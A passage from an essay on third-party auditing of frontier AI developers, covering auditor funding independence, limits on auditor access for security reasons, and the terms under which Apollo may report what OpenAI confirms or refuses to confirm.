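Auditors can also depend on their clients financially. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor with equal-sized clients would need at least seven to stay under 15%, which is hard in such a small industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar companies from paying their own auditors at AAL-3 and above, and calls for progress on other ways to fund audits by the end of 2026. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says governments and industry should make sure evaluators have funding.

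Security is also a reason to limit auditors' access. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites a count of 247 security incidents involving outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, and the theft of a frontier model would be worse than most of them. Companies can reduce the risk by having auditors work on site and on company computers, as METR now does at Anthropic.

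*Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should hold it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI goes a small way toward this. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.
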